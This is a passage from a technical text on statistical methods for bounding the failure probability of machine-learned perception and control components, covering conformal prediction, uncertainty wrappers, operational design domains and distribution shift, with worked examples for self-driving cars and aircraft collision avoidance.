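With 999 calibration examples and an error rate of 1%, the threshold is the 990th smallest score, because 0.99 × (999 + 1) = 990. If that score is 2.4 metres, the component reports each later estimate with a margin of plus or minus 2.4 metres.

The recipe works with any network and any score. A poor network makes large errors on the calibration set, which raises the threshold and widens the ranges. In the extreme case that Angelopoulos and Bates describe, the scores are pure noise and the sets are random selections of labels, just large enough to reach the target coverage. Two networks of very different quality can therefore have the same coverage but produce sets of different sizes.

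### Why the coverage is at least 99%

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration examples and the new case would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one operational profile are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are also exchangeable because every order is equally likely, even though each card affects what the next can be. Successive video frames are not exchangeable, because each frame resembles its neighbours and shuffling would destroy that pattern.

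Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove the guarantee in general. For the example, the proof takes three steps:

1. The network is fixed, so if the cases are exchangeable, their scores are too. The score of the new case's true answer is equally likely to come at any of the 1,000 positions when all the scores are sorted together.
2. The prediction set contains the true answer if that score is no higher than the 990th smallest of the other 999. This happens exactly when it is among the 990 smallest of all 1,000.
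3. The probability of that is 990/1,000, or 99%.

Ties between scores can only raise the coverage. The proof does not depend on the shape of the distribution or the inner workings of the network, so the method appeals to people who work with networks that nobody can analyse directly.

The guarantee restricts how the developer may use the calibration set. A network fits its training examples better than new ones, so calibrating on the training examples would give a threshold that is too low. Choosing a model by its calibration results causes a similar problem. In an exercise from Angelopoulos and colleagues, a developer calibrates two networks and keeps the one with the smaller errors on the calibration set. The guarantee no longer holds, because the chosen network's errors may be smaller partly by luck, much as a developer with 20 models can expect one of them to pass a test by luck.

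### One calibration set out of many

The 99% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new inputs. A developer has only one calibration set. If its examples happen to be easy, the threshold will be too low, and every later prediction will use that same threshold.

For independent examples without ties, coverage follows a beta distribution across calibration sets, with a mean of 1 − α and a variance of α(1 − α)/(n + 2). In the example, the standard deviation is the square root of 0.01 × 0.99/1,001, or about 0.3 percentage points. That is nearly a third of the 1% miss rate that an analyst would enter in the fault tree. About 95% of calibration sets would give a true miss rate between 0.5% and 1.7%. Angelopoulos and Bates consider 1,000 calibration examples enough for most purposes, but they illustrate this with an error rate of 10%, for which coverage typically falls between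 88% and 92%. Lower error rates need more examples for the same relative precision.

A developer who wants assurance about one particular calibration set can raise the threshold. With 999 examples, taking the 995th smallest score instead of the 990th keeps the true miss rate at or below 1% for about 97% of calibration sets. Four scores lie above this threshold, and the calculation is the same as for a component that fails four times in 999 tests. This assurance also requires independent examples, because a whole calibration set can be unrepresentative even when its examples are exchangeable.

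The method needs many calibration examples when the target error rate is very low. If the position in step 3 is higher than n, no calibration score can serve as the threshold, so the threshold is infinite and the set contains every possible answer. To avoid this, n must be at least 1/α − 1. An error rate of 1% requires 99 examples, the sign detector's limit of one in 5,000 requires 4,999 approaches, and a rate of one in a million requires 999,999 examples.

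Even then, the threshold is the largest score in the calibration set, and by the rule of three there is a 5% chance that the true miss rate exceeds three in a million. Conformal prediction seems to need only a third as much data as a 95% confidence limit of one in a million would, because it guarantees that rate only on average.

### Misses that do no harm and sets that do no good

Suppose the car decides when to brake from the near end of the reported range. If the range is 27.6 to 32.4 metres and the pedestrian is 33 metres away, the range misses the true distance, but the car only brakes slightly early, which harms nobody. Only a pedestrian closer than 27.6 metres is at risk. A developer can use a one-sided score, the estimate minus the true distance, so that a miss occurs only when the pedestrian is closer than the near end of the range. Some of these misses are still harmless, because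 the car may have enough room to stop.

A prediction set can also contain the true answer and still be too wide to be useful. If the predicted distance is 5 to 60 metres, the car must either brake for everyone or risk failing to brake when it should. Angelopoulos and colleagues use an even less informative method as a baseline in one of their proofs. It ignores the input and outputs the set of all possible answers with probability 1 − α, where α is the chosen error rate, and the empty set otherwise. For an error rate of 1%, its coverage is exactly 99%.

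If few pictures contain a pedestrian, a classifier that never reports one can still reach 99% overall coverage, just as it can reach 99% accuracy. Calibrating each label separately fixes this. The threshold for "pedestrian" then comes only from pictures that contain a pedestrian, and the prediction set omits that label in at most 1% of such pictures. If the car brakes whenever the label is in the set, the 1% limits the probability of missing a pedestrian in one picture. A limit per encounter requires calibrating on whole encounters.

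This limit doesn't restrict false alarms, since the label may also appear in many sets for empty roads. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that a label with fewer than about 1/α calibration examples appears in every set. If a car were calibrated on 50 pedestrians at an error rate of 1% and braked whenever the set included "pedestrian", it would brake constantly. Using coverage as a failure probability requires the same definitions as recall and a rule for how the car acts on the set.

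### Bounding expected harm

Conformal risk control replaces the question of whether the set contains the truth with a measure of how much harm follows. The developer chooses a loss between 0 and 1 for each outcome and a setting, λ, that makes the component more cautious as it increases. The method finds the smallest λ for which:

average loss on the calibration set ≤ α − (1 − α)/n

The expected loss on a new case is then at most α.

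In the car example, λ could be a margin in metres that the car subtracts from every estimated distance. The loss could be the car's speed when it hits the pedestrian divided by its speed before braking, so it would be 0 if the car stops in time and 1 if it never brakes. The car that was travelling at 50 km/h when it detected a pedestrian 15 metres ahead, and had slowed to 32 km/h at impact, would have a loss of 0.64. With 999 calibration encounters and a target of 0.01, the formula allows a total loss of up to 9, which could be nine encounters with no braking or 14 late detections like that one.

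The proof resembles the one for coverage. A new encounter adds at most 1 to the total loss, so the total over 1,000 encounters is at most 10 and the average is at most 0.01. By exchangeability, every encounter has the same expected loss, so the new encounter's expected loss is also at most 0.01. Strictly, this argument applies to the margin that the developer would have chosen using all 1,000 encounters. That margin is never larger than the one actually chosen, so the actual loss is no higher. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the method reduces to split conformal prediction, with nine calibration scores above the threshold.

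Angelopoulos and colleagues give other examples of losses that suit a task better than plain coverage. One is the share of vehicle pixels in an image that a network fails to mark. Requiring the network to mark every pixel correctly would be far too strict, because one wrong pixel at the edge of a lorry rarely matters.

The loss must never rise as λ increases, so it cannot include some real harms. A car with a larger margin brakes earlier for pedestrians but brakes more often for shadows, and another car may hit it from behind. If the loss included those collisions, it could rise with λ, and the guarantee would no longer hold. Angelopoulos and colleagues also assume that a large enough λ brings the loss down to zero, but no margin can do that when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van five metres ahead.

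An expected loss also enters the risk analysis later than a failure probability does. An AND gate requires the probability of a definite event, but an expected loss of 0.01 could mean one full-speed collision in 100 encounters or one slow collision in 10. The analyst can use the expected loss at the end of the calculation, when combining probabilities with consequences, provided that the loss is a fair measure of harm. Impact speed is only a rough measure, because the risk of death rises much faster than speed.

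### Coverage for each input

Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, an average over all inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates give an example with two groups of people, one making up 90% of the population and the other 10%. If the prediction sets always contain the truth for the first group and never for the second, marginal coverage is still 90%, which satisfies a 90% guarantee.

Conditional coverage would mean that the output contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α for each individual input. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee this for every possible distribution and still be informative, unless particular inputs recur, which camera images practically never do. Even on simple, well-behaved data, a method with this guarantee that predicts a number, such as a distance, would have to output an infinitely long range with probability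 at least 1 − α. It would therefore do no better than the baseline that ignores the input.

For any picture, say one of a pedestrian 40 metres away, and any wrong answer, say 5 metres, we can imagine a second world that is almost identical to the real one, except that this exact picture turns up with some tiny probability and its right answer is 5 metres. A method that guarantees conditional coverage everywhere must nearly always include 5 metres in its set for that picture in the second world. But a calibration set from the second world would almost certainly not contain the picture, so it would give the method no way to distinguish the two worlds. The method must therefore nearly always include 5 metres in the real world too. The same argument applies to every other picture and answer.

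An additional assumption, such as that similar pictures have similar distances, could rule out the second world. Anyone making the safety argument would then have to justify that assumption, which is not easy for a network whose output changes when a few pixels change.

A weaker requirement is that the miss rate be at most 1% in every possible group of inputs that makes up at least 1% of demands. A developer can achieve this by lowering the overall miss rate to 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000. Even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would make up at most 1% of it. This takes at least 9,999 calibration examples and makes the prediction sets larger for all inputs. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no method can do much better.

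Developers can get a separate guarantee for each group that they name in advance. They sort the calibration examples into the groups and calculate a threshold for each, and the usual proof then applies within each group. Suppose that 900 of the 999 calibration examples are from daytime and 99 are from night. If the nine highest scores are all from night, a single threshold will miss roughly one pedestrian in ten at night and hardly any by day. With separate thresholds, the daytime threshold is the 892nd smallest of 900 scores and the night threshold is the largest of 99. The average miss rate is then at most 1% in each group.

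The night figure is still much less certain, because it depends on a single extreme score. The true miss rate at night has a 37% chance of exceeding 1%. With one fewer night example, the threshold would be infinite. The guarantee also does not extend to smaller groups within a group, such as cyclists at night, and it requires developers to fix the groups before looking at the calibration scores. Coverage by group therefore helps most when engineers already know which conditions make the component perform worse and can collect plenty of examples in each.

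### From perception errors to a whole control loop

A range of distances does not show whether the car will hit anyone. To link these ranges to collisions, two papers from the University of Florida and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute pass conformal bounds to a verifier, a program that calculates everywhere a vehicle could go. The papers are *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) and *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025).

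Both treat the perception network's output as the correct position plus an error. The controller acts on this estimate, and known equations of motion determine where the vehicle goes next. If the error never exceeds a given bound, the verifier can calculate a reachable set for each time step, which contains every state the vehicle could be in. If none of these sets touches a wall, the vehicle cannot hit one as long as the bound holds.

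The bound is hard to obtain because it has to hold for an entire run. Images within a run are not exchangeable, so both papers use whole runs as the calibration cases. Both allow the errors to exceed their bounds at some point in at most 5% of runs. The simplest approach is to divide this 5% equally among the time steps. In a run of 90 steps, each would get 0.056%, and a finite bound would need at least 1,799 calibration runs.

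Waite and colleagues instead divide the allowed 5% chance of failure among regions of the state space, because a network's errors often depend on where the vehicle is. For each run, they record the largest error in each region over all time steps. Ordinary conformal prediction then gives one bound per region. With seven regions, each bound gets a seventh of the 5%, so the chance that any bound fails during the run is at most 5%. They don't need to divide the 5% further among time steps, since each region's largest error already covers all of them.

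A search algorithm chooses the region boundaries using a separate set of runs. It gives priority to tight bounds in regions that the vehicle visits often and early in a run, because an early error widens all the later reachable sets. Geng and colleagues also let the algorithm divide the 5% unevenly. Regions with small errors can get a smaller share, since the higher confidence this requires widens their bounds only slightly. That leaves more of the 5% for regions with large errors.

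The first system is Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. A network estimates the car's position from a grey-scale image, but in Waite and colleagues' setup the controller receives the true speed. The second system, which only Geng and colleagues tested, is a one-tenth-scale racing car taking a corner between walls. A network processes the car's laser distance readings, and a filter then smooths the estimates over time. Each system had 4,000 runs, half of them for testing. Both papers compare their method with an existing one that varies the bound over time instead of by region.

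The papers plot the error bounds and give numbers for the resulting reachable sets. On Mountain Car, where the track is 1.8 units long, a single error bound for the whole track led to reachable sets up to 0.939 wide, more than half the track. Using a separate bound for each of seven regions chosen by the algorithm cut the maximum width to 0.115. The table gives Geng and colleagues' results for both systems. For the time-based method, it uses the version with the narrowest sets or the greatest distance from the walls.

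| System | How the 5% is divided | Result | Test runs within the error bounds | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Equally among 7 regions | Widest set 0.115 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Mountain Car | Unevenly among 7 regions | Widest set 0.114 | 94.8% | 283 hours |
| Mountain Car | Time-based method | Widest set 0.177 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Racing car | Equally among 9 regions | 20.9 cm from the walls | 97.7% | 152 hours |
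| Racing car | Unevenly among 9 regions | 21.0 cm from the walls | 97.5% | 213 hours |
| Racing car | Time-based method | 20.0 cm from the walls | 94.7% | 198 hours |

Chance could explain coverage slightly below 95%. Using regions clearly helps on Mountain Car, though less than in the first paper, which compared its 0.115 with a time-based result of 0.225. On the racing car, the gain is about a centimetre. Dividing the budget unevenly made little difference in either case. Coverage above 97% on the racing car suggests that adding up the regions' shares is conservative, since a run that exceeds the bound in one region often exceeds it in another and is then counted twice.

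The racing car result is much closer to the failure rate required for a fault tree than a coverage figure for single images is. It supports the claim that the car hits a wall in at most 5% of runs. The true figure may be far lower, because the car will usually finish safely even when an error exceeds its bound. But 5% per run is a very loose limit. To lower it to 0.1% with nine equal regions, the developers would need at least 8,999 calibration runs through every region, and the wider error bounds might produce reachable sets that touch the walls.

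The limit also depends on the conditions of the calibration runs. Waite and colleagues trained the Mountain Car network without blurred images and then tested it with blur, which they present as evidence that the method can handle unfamiliar noise. The blur was new to the network, but all the calibration runs contained it, so the test did not challenge exchangeability. Blur that appeared only after calibration would challenge it, and the variants of conformal prediction that adjust for such changes need some information about them.

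A new controller would invalidate the bounds as well, because it would steer the car through different states. Waite and colleagues leave that problem to future work. The 5% covers only errors in perception. The equations of motion for the racing car assume that its tyres never slip, so an analyst would have to add a separate branch for slipping to the fault tree.

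## Operational design domains and failure probabilities that depend on context

The bounds for the racing car hold only in conditions like those of its calibration runs. Every figure for a learned component is limited in this way, so the fourth premise is that the figure holds in the conditions where the component is used. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 1,000 overall may miss one in 100 on rainy nights.

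### The domain of the system and the domain of the component

An operational design domain (ODD) is a statement of the conditions under which a system or component is meant to work. In the car industry, the term applies to the whole driving system. A carmaker might state that its system works only on motorways, in daylight and at up to 60 km/h.

EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning uses "operational domain" for the conditions that apply to the whole system and "ODD" for those that apply only to the learned component. The component's domain may be narrower. For instance, a landing aid may have to work in weather that its camera network cannot handle, so another part has to take over. The component's domain is occasionally wider, because training on a broader range of conditions can improve the network. The component's domain also includes parameters that nobody would list for a whole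 aircraft, such as the contrast of the camera image or the blur caused by vibration.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) derives a network's domain from the domain of the system that contains it. The example is a system that tells pilots how to avoid an imminent collision with another aircraft. The system's domain includes altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet and speeds up to 600 knots, and excludes adverse weather. One of its networks advises pilots to climb or descend. For altitude, that network needs only the difference between the two aircraft, so its domain replaces the altitude range with a difference of up to 10,000 feet either way.

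Their tables follow two conventions that matter for risk analysis. Permitted values are allowed in every combination, so a car's table that includes rain and darkness also includes rainy nights, even if nobody has tested them. Developers also assume that any condition missing from the table has no effect on the system, and they are supposed to check this later.

### From permitted conditions to an average

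An ODD lists the allowed conditions, whereas an operational profile describes how often each one occurs. Two taxi fleets can have the same ODD and very different profiles if one operates in a desert city and the other on a rainy coast.

EASA wants a component's ODD to contain the "range and distribution" of each parameter, but the distributions are hard to provide. Werner and colleagues' table for the climb-and-descend network lists 16 attributes, and they filled in distributions only for the seven with a single permitted value, such as the type of aircraft. They left the other nine until developers have collected data. Even then, the distributions will be those of the dataset, which may differ from how often each condition occurs in flight.

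An analyst who has the frequencies can calculate the overall figure as a weighted sum:

failure probability = sum over all contexts c of P(c) × P(failure in c)

Here P(c) is the share of demands that occur in context c. This is Pai's sum over inputs again, with the inputs sorted into groups. Suppose that a detector meets pedestrians in only two contexts:

| Context | Failure probability | Contribution if 5% of encounters are on rainy nights | Contribution if 20% are |
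|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 0.0001 | 0.000095 | 0.00008 |
| Rainy night | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.002 |
| **Overall** | | **about 0.0006** | **about 0.0021** |

The overall failure probability more than triples, although the network has not changed. If the detector's target in the fault tree is a failure probability of 0.001 per encounter, the detector meets it in the drier city but not in the wetter one. Even in the drier city, 84% of the failures happen on rainy nights.

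An analyst who knows the ODD but not the frequencies can safely claim only the figure for the worst context, 0.01, because a car could drive only on rainy nights and still be within the ODD. With separate figures for each context, the analyst also needs only a third city's share of rainy nights to estimate the detector's failure probability there, provided that rainy nights there are much like those in the test.

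Testers have to seek out rainy nights to get a useful separate figure for them. A random sample of 3,000 encounters in the drier city would include only about 150 on rainy nights. Even if the detector missed none of those, the rule of three would support an upper limit no lower than 0.02 on its miss probability in that context.

### Uncertainty wrappers

A car could also use the failure probability for its current context while driving, for instance to slow down when the probability is high. Michael Kläs and colleagues at Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, developed the uncertainty wrapper for this purpose. This software surrounds a trained model and attaches an estimated failure probability to each answer.

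*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes how the wrapper works. It measures features of the current conditions, which for a camera might be rain, darkness and blur. It then runs the input through a decision tree, which is a series of tests on those features, such as whether it is dark and whether more than 3 mm of rain is falling per hour. Each input ends up at one of the tree's end points, or leaves. During training, an algorithm picks the tests that best separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Developers then sort a fresh, representative set of labelled examples into the leaves and count the errors in each. From that count they calculate an upper confidence limit on the failure probability, and the wrapper reports this limit for every later input that reaches the leaf. A separate check estimates whether the input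 belongs to the intended application.

Suppose the developers calibrate a wrapper for the two-context detector on 6,000 encounters, 300 of them on rainy nights. A typical result would be no misses in daylight and three on rainy nights. At 95% confidence, the wrapper would then report an upper limit on the miss rate of about 0.0005 in daylight and 0.026 on rainy nights. Both limits are well above the true rates of 0.0001 and 0.01, but they would still indicate to the car that the risk is much higher on a rainy night. Group-wise conformal prediction also treats contexts separately, but it widens the detector's answers instead of estimating how often they are wrong.

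Two experiments show how large the leaves have to be. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) put a wrapper around an image network and gave the tree features from a series of inputs as well as from the current one. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) wrapped a model that identifies types of cell, such as lymphocytes, a kind of white blood cell. One version used separate trees for cells that the model classed as the target type and cells that it didn't. This split would also suit a pedestrian detector, because it separates false alarms from misses.

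Both experiments removed leaves with too few calibration examples. The smallest permitted leaf has its lowest possible limit when it contains no errors, and the minimum size and confidence level determine that limit. The last two columns use the same calculation as the rule of three.

| Wrapper | Smallest leaf | Confidence | Lowest possible limit | Error-free examples needed for a limit of 0.001 |
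|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series of inputs | 200 | 99.9% | 0.034 | 6,905 |
| Lymphocytes | 200 | 99% | 0.023 | 4,603 |
| Other cell types | 50 | 99% | 0.088 | 4,603 |

Larger leaves can have lower limits, but the limit for a leaf of 200 examples can't come near the 0.001 assumed in the car's fault tree. This is partly because the confidence levels are high, which reduces the chance that any of the limits is too low. With 20 leaves, that chance could be as high as 64% at 95% confidence, as it was for 20 models, but it is at most 2% at 99.9% confidence.

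The time-series experiment used only data from within the intended application, so it left out the separate check on whether an input belongs there. Its limits on failure probability therefore apply only to inputs already known to belong. Decision trees also have sharp boundaries. If a tree splits rainfall at 3 mm per hour, the reported limit can jump when rainfall increases from 2.9 to 3.1 mm per hour, even though the detector's true failure probability hardly changes.

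### Starting from the causes of a hazard

A decision tree identifies features that correlate with errors, whether or not they cause the errors. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) starts with the causes. Its example is a car that parks itself after the driver gets out. A neural network detects obstacles, and the car brakes if one is too close.

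They use a fault tree to break down one hazard, a collision with a pedestrian who was hidden by an object. For each event in the tree, they list the conditions that affect it. Fog, rain, snow, lighting, the angle of the sun and the car's speed affect whether the network detects the pedestrian. Speed and a wet or snowy surface also affect braking. These conditions make up the ODD, with numerical boundaries such as 0.77 cm per hour for heavy rain.

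They then convert the fault tree into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which each variable has a table giving its probability for every combination of values of the variables that influence it. When the car's sensors detect rain, the network recalculates the probabilities that depend on rain. It can also represent a condition that affects several events at once, as speed does here. Two further inputs are the share of relevant scenarios in the training data and how much the detector's outputs vary when parts of the detector are randomly switched off. The network produces a confidence score that changes as the car drives.

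An analyst should not enter this score in a fault tree as a failure probability. Experts supply the initial tables, which simulations or operating data may correct. The demonstration used a driving simulator with scripted weather changes, and the paper does not compare the score with how often the detector missed someone. The score also mixes evidence about the training data with evidence about performance, so adding pictures of fog to the training data could raise it even if the detector still missed everyone in fog.

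Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also used decision trees to refine the ODD's boundaries from simulated drives, but two of the published rules contradict each other. In the same light and fog, one rule puts any car above 44 km/h outside the ODD, while another puts cars above 57 km/h inside it if rainfall is at most 1.84 cm per hour. Engineers would have to review such rules before using them in a car.

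Unlike a wrapper's tree, the parking method gives reasons for including each condition, but it lacks the wrapper's error counts. The two could be combined by using the hazard analysis to choose the features and calibration data to set the limits.

### Contexts that are untested, unnamed or new

The number of contexts grows much faster than the number of features. The parking study has five levels of outdoor light, two of vehicle lighting, three of rain, five of fog, three of snow and three of speed, or 1,350 combinations. Some of these rarely occur, but supporting a limit of 0.001 in every combination would take about four million encounters without a miss. Two more features with three levels each would raise that to 36 million.

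EASA suggests dividing each parameter's range into intervals and counting the examples in each combination of intervals. Balduzzi and colleagues did something similar for their landing aid. The counts show where data are missing but not how the network would perform there.

Merging rare contexts with more common ones makes the counts larger but can hide the contexts where the detector performs worst. Suppose a leaf must have at least 200 examples, and the developers have 160 from rainy nights with no misses and 40 from snowy nights with four misses. If they merge the two, the leaf has an observed miss rate of 2%, although the detector missed 10% of pedestrians in the snow. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (2018), an early overview of the ideas behind the wrapper, warns that conditions with a large effect on accuracy may be scarce in representative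 data.

More data will not help if the ODD leaves out the important feature. Suppose that on rainy nights the detector misses 1.9% of people in dark clothes and 0.1% of everyone else. If half of all pedestrians wear dark clothes, it misses 1% overall. If winter coats raise that share to 90%, it misses 1.7%, even though the context is still "rain at night". Developers could discover the effect of clothing by screening recorded features for their influence on errors, as BMW has done. But a wrapper could not easily use this information at run time, because the car would have to detect a pedestrian before it could tell what the pedestrian was wearing.

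An input can also satisfy every condition in the ODD and still be unlike anything in the training data. A person in an inflatable dinosaur costume on a clear day is within any ordinary ODD for a pedestrian detector. EASA calls such an input a "novelty" if a better description of the domain, with at least one more parameter, would have excluded it. An "outlier" is outside the range of a parameter that the ODD already has, so a range check can catch it. Developers can add the missing parameter once they know about a novelty. Until then, the car needs to identify unusual images from the images themselves, using methods that detect changes in the inputs.

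Werner and colleagues found a gap of this kind in the MLEAP project's earlier ODD for collision avoidance. That ODD had only six parameters: the time until the aircraft come too close, the distance between them, their two speeds and two angles. Because it did not mention the type of aircraft, it also covered helicopters, which can manoeuvre differently from aeroplanes. The newer version is limited to aeroplanes and specifies how quickly the pilot's own aircraft must be able to turn.

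### A network whose inputs can all be tested

Collision avoidance is a favourable case because its networks take a few numbers as input instead of an image. The networks replace a table that gives the best advice for each situation. Even a reduced version of the table for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a current flight computer may have 512 MB.

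Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, trained networks on simplified, open-source versions of the tables. The horizontal networks advise turning left or right, and the vertical ones advise climbing or descending. Each input has a limited number of possible values. A horizontal network, for example, receives one of 32 distances and two angles with 41 possible values each, giving 32 × 41 × 41 = 53,792 combinations. The researchers tested every combination and stored the correct advice for each one that a network got wrong. In use, the system checks this store first and uses the network only if the combination is not there.

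| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Input combinations per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Stored corrections, approximately | 7,500 | 810,000 |
| Total size | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |

Without the corrections, the vertical networks could fail in far more than 2.23% of real encounters, depending on the operational profile. The corrections make the failure probability zero for every combination, so the weighted sum is zero for any profile. "Failure" here means giving different advice from the original table, so an analyst would still need evidence that the table's advice prevents collisions.

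The result is exact only at the tested combinations. Real distances and angles fall between them, and the system rounds each situation to the nearest combination. The original tables interpolate between neighbouring entries, so the system and the tables can disagree away from the tested combinations. An earlier study, which Christensen and colleagues discuss, verified whole ranges of inputs, but only for fixed speeds and one value of the time to closest approach.

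The simplified tables also cover much less than the intended domain. In the horizontal tables, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second (about 118 knots), whereas the ODD from Werner and colleagues allows speeds up to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a horizontal network for the full range of conditions would have about 1.2 billion combinations. That number is finite, unlike the number of scenes a camera might face, but the stored corrections would probably take far more memory.

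Even an ODD with exact numerical ranges can rest on unrealistic assumptions. In their ODD, Werner and colleagues assume that satellite positions have no error and that the pilot's reaction time is zero seconds. Pai allows a pilot three seconds to react while taxiing. Two aircraft closing at 600 knots get about 930 metres nearer to each other in that time, so advice that is correct for an instant reaction may come too late for a human pilot.

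## What distribution shift does to a measured failure probability

A measured failure probability applies to the demands in the tests that produced it. If the tests included rainy nights and rainy nights later become more common, an analyst can update the figure by changing the weights in the weighted sum over contexts. Other differences between test inputs and inputs in use are harder to correct for, and some leave the analyst without a figure.

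### Changed frequencies, changed answers and new inputs

Researchers usually classify distribution shifts by which part of the distribution changes, as the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) does. In covariate shift, inputs become more or less frequent, but the right answer for each stays the same. In label shift, the answers change in frequency, as when more pictures contain a pedestrian but pedestrians look the same as before. In concept shift, the right answer for a given input changes. A risk analyst also has to ask whether the new inputs resemble any of the test inputs.

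| What changes | Example | Use of the old tests |
|---|---|---|
| How often known inputs occur | Winter brings more rainy nights | Reweight the results |
| The right answer for an input | A government bans a chemical, so a safety filter should now block messages it was right to pass | Relabel the inputs and score the old outputs again |
| The kinds of input | Electric scooters arrive in a city where the tests included none | None for the scooters, which need new tests |

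Reweighting is again importance sampling, with the old tests as the sampling distribution. It fails for scooters because the old tests included none, so there are no scooter results to reweight.

Changing equipment can alter every input without changing the mix of pedestrians. *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (2026) rendered identical simulated driving scenes with different camera arrangements and found that the arrangement alone could shift performance substantially. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) models changes in the population separately from changes in how a model's input features are produced, and adjusts old labelled data for both. In controlled experiments, this generally improved estimates of current performance.

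### How far a small shift can move the figure

There is a general limit on the damage. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event. If the distributions cover both the inputs and their right answers, "the component fails" is one such event, so for an unchanged component:

new failure probability ≤ old failure probability + total variation distance

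If testers measured a failure probability of 0.0001 and the distance is 0.01, the new failure probability could be as high as 0.0101, or 101 times the old one. This would happen if encounters with scooter riders replaced 1% of all encounters, the detector had handled all the replaced encounters correctly, and it missed every scooter rider. The failure probability could also stay the same or fall.

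The same shift can multiply a small failure probability by much more than a large one. At a distance of 0.01, a failure probability of 0.1 could rise only to 0.11, while one in a billion could rise to about 0.01, ten million times its original value. To guarantee that a failure probability of 0.0001 at most doubles, an analyst would have to show that the distance is no more than 0.0001. That is about as hard as measuring the failure probability itself, because a new kind of input that makes up 0.0001 of demands has a 5% chance of being absent from 30,000 recordings.

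The distance between two sets of images can also be large for irrelevant reasons, such as a new colour of bus. Barber, Candès and colleagues point out in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (2022) that comparing the distributions of the model's errors is enough, and these may be much closer together. But measuring errors requires labelled examples from the new conditions, and anyone with enough of those could estimate the new failure probability directly.

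Coverage guarantees also weaken under distribution shift. If the inputs shift by a distance of 0.01 after calibration, a 99% guarantee becomes a 98% guarantee. For gradual drift, Barber and colleagues give older calibration examples less weight, which limits the loss of coverage if recent examples resemble the next input. On Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to it. However, weighting shrinks the usable calibration set. If each example counts 1% less than the one after it, the weights never add up to more than 99, however long the record, so the method cannot give a finite range for any error rate below 1%.

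### Reweighting the calibration set

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) showed how to restore coverage when only the input frequencies change. The method weights each calibration score in proportion to its input's new frequency divided by its old one, whereas ordinary conformal prediction weights all calibration scores equally. It assigns the new input's own weight to an infinite score.

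Suppose 50 of 1,000 calibration encounters were on rainy nights, and rainy nights then rise from 5% to 20% of encounters. Each rainy-night score now has a weight of 4 and each daylight score a weight of about 0.84, for a total of 1,000. A new rainy-night encounter adds 4, bringing the total to 1,004. For an error rate of 1%, the scores above the threshold can have a combined weight of at most 10.04. The new encounter accounts for 4 of that, leaving about 6. If the highest scores all come from rainy nights, only one of them can lie above the threshold, compared with nine in the ordinary method, so the ranges become wider. If rainy nights rose to 60% of encounters, the new encounter's weight of 12 would exceed the limit by itself, and the range on a rainy night would include every distance.

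Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, with a coverage target of 90%, and created a shift by resampling the test data. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of unshifted cases but only 82.2% of shifted ones. Weighting raised coverage of the shifted cases to 90.8%, although coverage varied more from split to split because uneven weights reduce the effective sample size. The rule of thumb they use for this reduction would make the 1,000 encounters in the car example equivalent to about 680.

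The experiment used the true weights, which the researchers knew because they had created the shift. The guarantee requires exact weights, but developers can estimate them from plenty of unlabelled inputs. It also assumes that the right answer for each input has not changed and that every input possible now was also possible during calibration. The weights are easy to estimate for a few named contexts but not for raw camera images, and weights based on rain and darkness will not account for a change in pedestrians' clothing. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a similar correction for label shift.

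### Adjusting after every answer

Adaptive conformal inference needs no model of the shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the method change its working error rate after each prediction:

next rate = current rate + γ × (target rate − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the last prediction set left out the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With a target of 1% and the paper's step size of 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.00495, which makes the next set wider. A correct set raises the rate by 0.00005, so 99 correct sets cancel one miss. If the rate falls below zero, the method outputs every possible answer until the rate recovers.

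Gibbs and Candès prove that the average miss rate approaches the target for any sequence of inputs and answers. In this example, the average over T predictions differs from the 1% target by at most about 199/T. After 1,000 predictions, this bound still allows an average miss rate of 20%, and guaranteeing a rate below 2% takes about 20,000 predictions.

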